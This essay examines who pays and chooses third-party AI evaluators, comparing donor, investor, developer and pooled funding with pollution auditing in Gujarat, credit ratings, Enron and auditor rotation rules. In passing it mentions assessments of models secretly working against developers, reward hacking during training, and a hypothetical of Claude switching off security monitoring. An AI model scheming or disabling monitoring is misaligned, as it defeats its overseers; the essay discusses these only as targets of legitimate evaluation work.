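METR has gone furthest in avoiding industry funding, refusing money from AI companies and gifts from frontier companies' employees. It still secured about $71 million in commitments from donors over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Donors often pay their commitments over several years, so doubling the $71 million would not give METR's annual income. Still, the amount is more than five times the 2024 figure, which is enough to rule out the common objection that donations could never pay for serious work.

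METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR now also lists foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and private donors including Dylan Field and Geoff Ralston. The number of donors is somewhat reassuring, but the list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether METR could easily replace its largest donor.

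Donations let METR take on work that no customer has ordered, and work inside a developer at METR's own expense. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was discussing such an arrangement with METR in September 2026. It is partly fair to say, following Epoch's reasoning, that this looks like charities subsidizing a very rich company, which learns about its own flaws for free. But METR publishes its assessments, which give the public and governments something that Anthropic's own reports couldn't provide.

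A less obvious weakness is that donors influence which dangers get attention. Someone who fears that humanity will lose control of AI may well pay for tests of scheming, but probably won't pay to find out whether a chatbot gives bad tax advice. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, so it attracts donors who share that concern, and tests for other problems need other funders.

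### Investors

Vals AI has raised $40 million in an investment round. Unlike donors, investors expect a profit, so the company has to sell something. Its incentives depend mainly on who buys. A law firm choosing between two models wants accurate scores and will stop paying for bad ones, while a developer paying for a score on its own model would prefer a high one.

A developer may also gain more from buying an investor-backed evaluator than from hiring it. The clearest case is Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That reflects well on its motives, but the prospect of a sale that large could influence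 a company's owners much more than any testing fee, and a rule against fees that depend on results wouldn't cover it.

Evaluators can also be investors in the AI industry. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks through a diversified portfolio, and says that any gains help pay for its mission. This gives it a financial stake in the industry's success. Disclosing that stake is probably enough for research on the industry as a whole, since one report is unlikely to affect the value of a broad portfolio. But if Epoch tested the safety of a company's model while holding that company's shares, it would fail Anthropic's criterion that evaluators hold no equity in the company under review.

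### Government money

Governments pay for some evaluation by employing testers. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. Governments also pay private evaluators. AISI is one of METR's financial supporters, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

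Neither payment depends on whether a developer liked METR's last report. The main risk is political. A new minister can cut a budget or change an institute's priorities, and a government seeking investment from AI companies may not want its own testers to embarrass them.

The payments also make the organisations in this small field less independent of each other than they look. AISI tests models, works with METR as a partner and gives it money. If AISI and METR both concluded that a model was safe, the funding wouldn't make either conclusion wrong, but their agreement would be slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

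Private money also pays for some of the questions used in government tests. The charity Open Philanthropy has noted that developers' unreleased models have already been tested on benchmarks it funded. Its examples include LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking. Taxpayer-funded testers from the British and American governments used both on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

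*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred. It distinguishes four approaches to development: a government works alone, a government works with a contractor, a third party works with a grant, or an AI company does the work. One party can therefore pay to develop a test and another to run it. Both matter when tracing the money, because whoever pays for development has some influence over which dangers the test can detect.

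### Free tokens, computers and desks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. METR describes the amount as significant but says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. OpenAI, however, includes free credits among the forms of compensation it offers assessors. A developer may therefore treat free use of its models as payment even if the evaluator doesn't count it as funding.

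Whether free tokens from a developer count as payment or access depends on how the evaluator uses them. Tokens for testing the developer's own model are better understood as access. If METR had to buy the tokens it needs to test a new OpenAI model, its donors would be paying OpenAI to let METR check OpenAI's product.

But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering. Free tokens for this work save an evaluator money, and that saving is hard to distinguish from a donation. Evaluators' need for tokens is also growing because they now use AI to do part of the evaluating. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged that the agents had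 much worse judgment than people.

METR could make its disclosure more precise by publishing the list price of the free tokens it used each year, split between testing and other work. Readers could then compare that figure with its donations. The list price would overstate what the tokens cost the developer, but it would show how much METR would have to pay if it no longer got them free. The split matters because METR could probably move its engineering work to another company's model, but it couldn't test an unreleased model without access to that model.

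For an outside evaluator, donated computing power can be worth more than donated tokens. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it internally and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, but even before anyone signed a contract, their limited resources had ruled out running the experiment themselves.

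Embedded evaluators receive even more. Reuters reported in October 2026 that six METR employees have company hardware and office space at Anthropic. These are worth little compared with METR's budget, and for security reasons Anthropic would be unlikely to let outsiders handle its secrets on their own machines. The equipment matters mainly because Anthropic can take it back.

### Anthropic and Accenture

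Anthropic and its business partner Accenture, a consulting firm, have announced the largest sum yet for outside evaluation. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) presented the partnership as the first step towards keeping Amodei's promise to embed evaluators. Accenture's Faculty business would lead the work. The evaluators would test models and safeguards, follow decisions inside Anthropic and verify that it was keeping its safety commitments.

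Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It cited the importance and urgency of the task, and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had already proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June. In the headline *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying its evaluator while saying that things shouldn't work this way. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because no pooled or government source was ready to pay for the work and waiting for one would have delayed it. If Anthropic is still paying Accenture directly in five years, others can judge the arrangement by Anthropic's own standard.

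The deal isn't exclusive. Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture will offer similar services to other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This may explain why Accenture would invest so much of its own money, as it appears to be preparing to sell evaluation to the whole industry, with Anthropic as an early and prominent client.

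#### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already helping to sell Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. In March 2026 Accenture announced Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" to clients. It is also a major customer. Stanciuc reports that no other organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

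Earlier in 2026, Accenture projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, would more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

If Faculty discovered Claude switching off security monitoring on company networks, it would have found the kind of problem embedded evaluators are meant to find. The finding would also worry Cyber.AI's customers and lead to awkward conversations between Accenture's consultants and their clients. Faculty's testers might still report it, but doing so would be against their employer's interest.

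Accenture has some reasons to be strict. Its clients would blame it if Claude caused damage, so it benefits from finding flaws early. It also has many other customers and could survive losing Anthropic's fee far more easily than a small nonprofit could. Anthropic adds that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, which many safety researchers don't. These are good arguments for using Accenture as a tester but weaker ones for relying on what it publishes, because fixing a flaw quietly would protect its clients just as well as reporting it publicly, without hurting sales.

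This conflict is harder to remove than the one created by the fee. Even if a government or a pooled fund paid the whole bill, Accenture would still train thousands of people to deploy Claude and sell a product that depends on it.

#### How large the billion is

Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, nearly 15 times what METR received in contributions in 2024. This is only a rough comparison, because METR had already received its money, while Anthropic plans to invest in capacity, which might include recruitment, training, software and computers. The investment is not a fee for a certain number of tests, and the money may arrive unevenly, with little in the first year.

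Adding the two companies' billions together could also mislead. If Anthropic pays Accenture and Accenture spends the money on testers, both could count the same dollars as investment. Some of Accenture's spending may also go towards services for other developers.

The plan could change who pays for this field even if most of the money never reaches outside evaluators. A quarter of Anthropic's $1 billion would give them $50 million a year from a single developer, more than three times the contributions METR received in 2024. Donors could remain important to METR while providing a shrinking share of the field's total funding.

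#### The partners that followed

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, it was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Reuters, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report.

Anthropic's evaluators include Faculty, a commercial partner that it pays, and METR, a nonprofit that takes none of its money. If both examined the same model and Faculty was consistently more lenient, that could suggest that the payment and the sales partnership had influenced its findings. But METR currently has much more access than the other evaluators, so a milder report from Faculty could also mean that it had seen less.

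### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, two months after Altman said it would follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators. The four have very different sources of income, so they show some of the ways to fund an evaluator.

| Assessor | What it will do | Length | Where its money usually comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Market-rate fees |
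| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase, with a second assessment under discussion | Donations |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Donations, and earned revenue for about a fifth |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, find faults and help to fix them | Continuing collaboration | Investors, among them Anthropic in 2025 |

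Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but the model can learn to get the reward by the wrong means. OpenAI has selected one training run, and METR will choose its own priorities within it.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. SecureBio, by comparison, had four days to evaluate Astra. thezvi notes that OpenAI will also supply Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests, so the payment in kind could be substantial whatever the fee.

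OpenAI's 2025 policy offers to pay assessors. METR's rules require it to refuse, while Apollo's and Transluce's allow them to accept. Assessors covered by a single announcement can therefore have quite different financial ties to OpenAI, and a reader who sees only the phrase "four independent assessors" won't know this.

Goodfire fits the phrase least well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this seems a lot like contract work, and I agree, because if OpenAI pays for the help, it is paying an ordinary supplier. Helping a developer debug its training is valuable and may well make the models safer, but a company that helps repair a model is badly placed to judge afterwards whether the model is sound.

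Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection still holds, and METR's agreement is the best example. METR refused OpenAI's money but did not get the broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's AI systems that it had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was less expansive.

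## Separating the payer from the choice of evaluator

OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, including METR, which takes no money from OpenAI. Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate powers, and a developer has both when it pays for the evaluation.

The argument against developer-pays has four premises:

1. The developer chooses its evaluator.
2. The developer can later switch to another evaluator, or stop using one.
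3. The evaluator cares about the fees it could earn from that developer in future.
4. The developer is more likely to leave after a bad report than after a good one.

If all four conditions are true, an unfavorable report costs the evaluator money on average, even when the fee for the report is flat. The first two are true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current arrangements. The third depends on the evaluator and is most plausible for a small firm with few clients. The fourth is plausible because few companies like paying for bad news, but it is hard to check in AI because a developer doesn't have to explain why it dropped an evaluator.

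A made-up example gives a sense of the amounts. A developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator expects five more years of work. A bad report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, an increase of 30 percentage points. The expected loss is the yearly fee, times the number of years, times the extra chance of losing them:

$2 million × 5 × 0.30 = $3 million

This is more than the evaluator earns from the report itself, but it is revenue, and an evaluator with a 20% profit margin would lose only $600,000 in profit. A reputation for toughness might also win it other clients.

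Reforms to evaluators' pay change different parts of this sum, and some don't change it at all.

| Reform | What it changes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee whatever the result | Removes any bonus for a good result, but not the hope of future work | $3 million |
| Payment from a pooled fund, with the developer still choosing | Nothing in the sum | $3 million |
| An outside body assigns the evaluator | Extra chance of losing the work falls to zero | $0 |
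| A fixed term with two years left | Years fall from five to two | $1.2 million |
| Five-year contract that the developer can't cancel | Extra chance falls to zero until renewal | $0 until renewal |
| More clients | Nothing in the sum, but the loss is a smaller share of income | $3 million |
| Random re-checks of the evaluator's work | Adds a cost to a false report | $3 million, against the cost of getting caught |

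Pooling the money achieves little by itself, because a developer that still chooses its evaluator can direct the pool's fee to a more lenient one. Having someone else assign the evaluator achieves much more, and it would work even if the developer kept paying, provided the developer couldn't set or withhold the fee. It would also help an evaluator like METR, which has no fee to lose but hopes for future access.

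Re-checks instead make a soft report risky. If a second team re-checks one report in five and always spots a false one, getting caught must cost the evaluator more than $15 million to outweigh the $3 million. An evaluator with two other clients of the same size expects $20 million from them over five years, so the threat of losing both would be enough. If the second team spotted only half of the false reports, getting caught would have to cost more than $30 million, and that threat would be too small.

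### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested several of these reforms together on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The economists ran it with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the regulator. The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more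 than three years in a row.

The system still worked badly. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices factories were paying, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

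The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reforms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this type themselves, re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
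- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. A narrow pass was probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than an implausibly clean result.

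Under the old system, auditors reported readings as within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did, across all pollutants. The reforms cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued under the reformed system, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed system, which suggests that the reform changed how firms reported rather than just attracting better firms to the better-paid work.

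About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, so capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

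The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits evidently changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

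#### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the reformed system was subject to all the reforms, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all the assigned auditors became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

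The researchers also expected the parts to depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but their work wasn't re-checked, they could pocket the extra money and skip the measurements. If their work was re-checked but factories still chose whom to hire, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient. And if auditors were randomly assigned but the fee was too low, none could afford to do honest work.

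The experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding works. It also didn't test a pool of industry money. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the factories couldn't threaten to stop contributing, as AI developers could with a voluntary fund.

#### How far it carries over to AI

Gujarat's strongest evidence for AI is that the same firms reported differently under different incentives, since that is not specific to pollution. The size of the improvement is a much less useful guide, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings. There is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against such behaviour. AI evaluations may have much less bias to remove, or a subtler kind, such as a generous reading of an ambiguous result.

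Re-checking AI evaluations would also be harder. The colleges repeated the auditors' pollution measurements in the same places with the same methods. A second AI evaluator could rerun a fixed set of questions on a saved copy of a model, and a large difference in scores would need explaining. But two honest red teams could attack the same safeguards and get different results because one had a better idea. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, both might stick to familiar attacks, so an accuracy bonus suits fixed tests much better than red-teaming.

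The researchers could detect false reports partly because so many readings fell just below the limit. Regulators could look for the same pattern in AI test results, just below the thresholds developers set for dangerous capabilities. But regulators would need many results from comparable tests, and a typical system card cites only about two outside evaluations.

Gujarat also had a pool of similarly qualified auditors, and more of them volunteered for the assigned work than the study needed. Its regulator could shut factories, yet roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to give it access.

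Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that auditors and re-checkers might start colluding if the system lasted longer than two years.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt) usually chooses and pays the agency, while investors rely on the rating. This arrangement is very close to developer-pays red-teaming.

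Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether the arrangement distorts ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which supports the third premise, that future fees matter. General harshness by the investor-paid agency wouldn't explain why the gap widened with the other agency's business.

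Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors in slices. An internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could see the risk. An AI evaluator might likewise employ people who find a flaw, yet publish a milder conclusion than theirs, so hiring better experts wouldn't necessarily help.

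American officials have tried to weaken issuers' influence over credit rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This secures an agency's fee for the current rating, but the agency could still lose the issuer's business over the next five years.

In May 2010 the Senate passed a much stronger proposal from Senator Al Franken. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, would have chosen the agency that gave each complex debt product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings from agencies it preferred. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first, and in its 2012 report the SEC discussed the options without adopting the system.

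Franken's plan separated the choice of rater from the payment without needing a pooled fund, which makes it a useful model for AI. But it has no track record. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party directly hired the auditor.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it depended on Enron's fees and didn't want to upset a valuable client.

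The other services more than doubled what Andersen stood to lose. A pooled fund that paid for the audit would have left Enron in control of the remaining $27 million. Accenture's work deploying Anthropic's models poses the same problem. (Accenture was itself Andersen's consulting arm until the two separated in 2000.)

Enron also shows that having many clients doesn't fully protect an auditor's independence. It provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived losing it, but it was an enormous client for the Houston partners who ran the audit. Accenture can likewise do without Anthropic's fee, but the Faculty staff who evaluate Anthropic's models may worry about losing their jobs without it. Their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on keeping the client.

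Andersen is a single case, remembered because it ended so badly, so it can't show how often auditors give in to a client. Bazerman and colleagues, whose work Duflo and colleagues discuss, suggest that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests may find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, an evaluator could be biased without thinking about the next contract. The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging, since changing the incentives made auditors more truthful, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator spends months inside a developer.

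After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. The audited company still hires and pays its auditor, but a committee of its independent directors must now choose the firm.

### Who would pay and choose under the AI proposals

#### A voluntary fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both select and pay evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels of investment, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the audit fees of large American companies.

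Six companies paying within that range would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year. Because the contribution is a share of spending, the fund would grow as developers bought more computers. The top of the range, $50 million, is a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation, so most developers could probably afford a higher rate.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set criteria for evaluators, such as experience in red-teaming and good security, and approve a list of methods. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

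#### A levy

If contributions to the fund were compulsory, they would amount to a levy. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, gets most of its money from a yearly fee that listed companies must pay. This is only a partial precedent, because the fee funds the oversight of auditors and not the audits themselves.

A levy needs a definition of who owes it. Legislators could borrow one that Anthropic (2026) wrote for safety obligations, not for a levy. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small start-up would owe nothing, which partly answers Sacks's worry that the cost of testing would shut small companies out.

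#### Government money

Under direct government funding, taxpayers would pay instead of developers. An agency could give grants to evaluators, hire them for particular tests or employ its own. Anthropic would like a government agency to eventually be able to carry out complete evaluations, including testing for dangerous capabilities and judging the overall risk, and thinks this could supplement or even replace private evaluators. Evaluators on an agency's own staff wouldn't have to compete for developers' business. But if the same agency also set the standards and judged the results, its mistakes would be harder to notice.

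#### Insurance

Paying for inspection through insurance is an old idea. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a family of inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. An insurer that pays for inspections has a reason to want defects found early, because it must also pay for the damage if a boiler explodes.

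Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer much lower premiums to AI developers that pass credible outside assessments. They acknowledge that this is difficult because an AI disaster, unlike a car crash, could be global, and that the approach would need strong liability laws. Without such laws, a developer might not have to pay for much of the harm it caused, so it would have little reason to buy insurance.

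Another difficulty is that an insurer bears losses only up to the limit of its policy. If a policy paid at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $1 billion one. Insurers could therefore pay for good testing against common failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, but they would probably fund too little testing against the catastrophes that most concern METR and SecureBio.

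#### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in its June 2026 framework. It mentions a common industry fund as one possible safeguard but leaves the details open, including how much anyone should pay.

The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping," in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. This resembles Franken's plan. Rigorous evaluators could get more work, although ratings based on public reasoning might favour well-written reports over accurate ones.

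However, the framework only suggests that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random. It requires each developer to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator, starting within six months of the law. If legislators adopted that requirement and left the safeguards for later, they would make evaluation compulsory but still let developers choose their evaluators, which is the first premise of the argument against having developers pay.

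| Proposal | Who collects | Who allocates | Who can withdraw | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | An independent nonprofit, from developers | The nonprofit | Any developer, if contributions are voluntary | The largest contributors, by threatening to leave or shaping the criteria |
| Levy on developers | A regulator or tax authority | A public or independent body | No single developer, but legislators can repeal it | Developers that lobby the body, or politicians who appoint its board |
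| Government funding | The treasury, from taxpayers | An agency | The government, at each budget | The party in power, or companies it wants to please |
| Insurance | Insurers, through premiums | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | Developers that change insurer or go without cover, and insurers that leave the market | Developers that shop for an undemanding insurer |
| Anthropic's framework | A government or a common industry fund | The developer by default, or an agency that assigns evaluators | Depends on which source pays | Developers where they still choose, or whoever influences the ratings |

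### Objections

Developers might still control a shared fund that they pay into for evaluations. Suppose four developers each give the fund $30 million a year, and its director knows that assigning a tough evaluator would make one of them 10 percentage points more likely to leave. Over five years, that assignment would cost the fund an expected $15 million ($30 million × 5 × 0.10). The pressure to avoid upsetting the developer would move from the evaluator to the director.

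Koivula and Tlaie hope that an independent administrator would prevent this, and note that the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, initially ran the AI Safety Fund. An administrator without industry ties would help, but it couldn't stop a contributor from leaving. Requiring companies to commit contributions several years in advance would help more, and a levy would almost entirely remove the threat of withdrawal. Even a voluntary fund would be better than developers paying evaluators directly, because a developer would have to publicly abandon the whole fund to punish one evaluator.

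Ministers can cut public funding after an embarrassing report. A levy set by a fixed formula would be harder to cut quietly, since legislators would have to change the law. Separating the body that allocates the money from the ministry that promotes the industry would also help. But no public arrangement is entirely safe from a determined government, which is a good reason to keep some charitable funding, so that donors could still fund METR if ministers lost interest.

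The objection about skill is more practical. A random draw might send a biology laboratory to test a model's hacking ability, or give a difficult alignment assessment to a group that had never done one. An AI agency could avoid this by drawing only from evaluators qualified for the risk in question, with separate lists for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants only to certified auditors and gave more plants to firms with more teams.

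Some of those lists would be very short. With three qualified groups, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. If only one group qualified, it would be chosen without a draw, but the developer still couldn't reject it for being too strict. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator only for a specific reason, such as poor security or work for a rival, because an unlimited right to object would give the choice back to the developer. The agency should decide whether the objection is fair.

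An assigned evaluator also needs time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings. A frontier developer is far more complicated than a textile mill, and an evaluator that came once for a few weeks would spend much of its time finding out where to look.

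## Rotating evaluators

A rotation rule requires the evaluator, or its lead staff, to be replaced after a fixed term. This stops an evaluator from depending on one developer indefinitely, but it also removes evaluators once they know the developer well. American accountants have had a rotation rule since the 1970s, and regulators still disagree about whether to replace only the person in charge of an audit or the whole firm.

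In AI, "rotation" could refer to several arrangements. Suppose METR had worked inside Anthropic for five years. METR could put a different person in charge of the team, or Anthropic could be required to replace METR with another organisation. An agency could also draw an evaluator at random for each new model. If METR were one of three organisations in the draw, it would have a one-in-three chance of staying each time, so a draw doesn't guarantee a change. Anthropic could also bring in Apollo and SecureBio alongside METR. This may achieve some of the same things, but it isn't rotation because nobody leaves.

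| Arrangement | Hope of future work | Knowledge of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| New lead staff | The organisation keeps the client, so little changes | The rest of the team keeps most of it |
| New organisation | Shrinks as the term runs out | The successor starts again, with whatever its predecessor hands over |
| Random draw for each model | A harsh report can't affect the next draw | A newcomer starts again whenever the draw changes the evaluator |
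| Several evaluators at once | Each still wants to come back | Each keeps its own |

### Why make an evaluator leave

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits how long an audit firm can keep a client, mainly because of the "familiarity threat", the risk that auditors grow too trusting of clients they know well. An evaluator who has worked with the same engineers for three years may accept an explanation that a stranger would question. Evaluators also find it awkward to report a flaw they missed the year before. A newcomer, who didn't approve the earlier work, has less reason to defend it.

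Rotation also reduces the evaluator's financial incentive to please the developer. The made-up evaluator from earlier earns $2 million a year from a developer and would be 30 percentage points more likely to lose the client after a bad report. Under a three-year limit, a bad report costs it an expected $1.2 million in the first year, when two years of fees remain, $600,000 in the second year and nothing in the third. A ten-year limit would make no difference until the sixth year, because the evaluator expected only five more years of work. If the evaluator can return after a break, some of the incentive to please the developer remains.

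An evaluator may also work harder if it knows a rival will soon take over, because the rival could find what it missed. Accounting researchers call this the embarrassment effect.

A new red team can find flaws that the previous team missed. If one team finds 60% of a model's flaws and a second team with unrelated ideas finds 60% of the rest, together they find 84%. The first team would probably find far fewer new flaws by trying again. Real teams read the same research and share many ideas, so a second team would add less than this example suggests. Rotation also matters because a developer can make a familiar team less useful over time by training the model on its attacks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often won't promise not to train on evaluation data. A model trained on last year's attacks could resist the same team this year and still be vulnerable to anyone else.

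### What a change costs

A long-serving evaluator knows which logs are reliable, who made a decision and what the developer promised after the last incident. Much of this never gets into a report. An evaluator with only a year at a developer would also have little reason to build tools for that developer's systems.

More people would also learn the developer's secrets. METR has six employees inside Anthropic. If three organisations took turns and each sent six people, 18 people would have had that access after three terms. Some of their organisations would then move on to Anthropic's rivals. Confidentiality agreements would still bind the evaluators, but they would remember how Anthropic trains its models.

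### Rotation rules for auditors

Before 2002, the lead partner on an American audit could stay for seven years and return after two. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, cut the limit to five years for the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit. Both must then stay away for five years. Under the SEC's rules (2003), some other partners can stay for seven. The audit firm itself can stay for as long as the client wants.

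The Act also ordered a study of whether audit firms should rotate. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* quotes the official conclusion from 2003 that compulsory firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and quality, given its costs and the loss of knowledge. The American audit oversight board later returned to the idea but dropped it in early 2014 under political pressure.

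That April the European Union went the other way. Its regulation covers listed companies, banks and insurers, and has limits for both firms and people:

- An audit firm can serve a client for at most ten years, and then neither it nor other EU members of its network can return for four.
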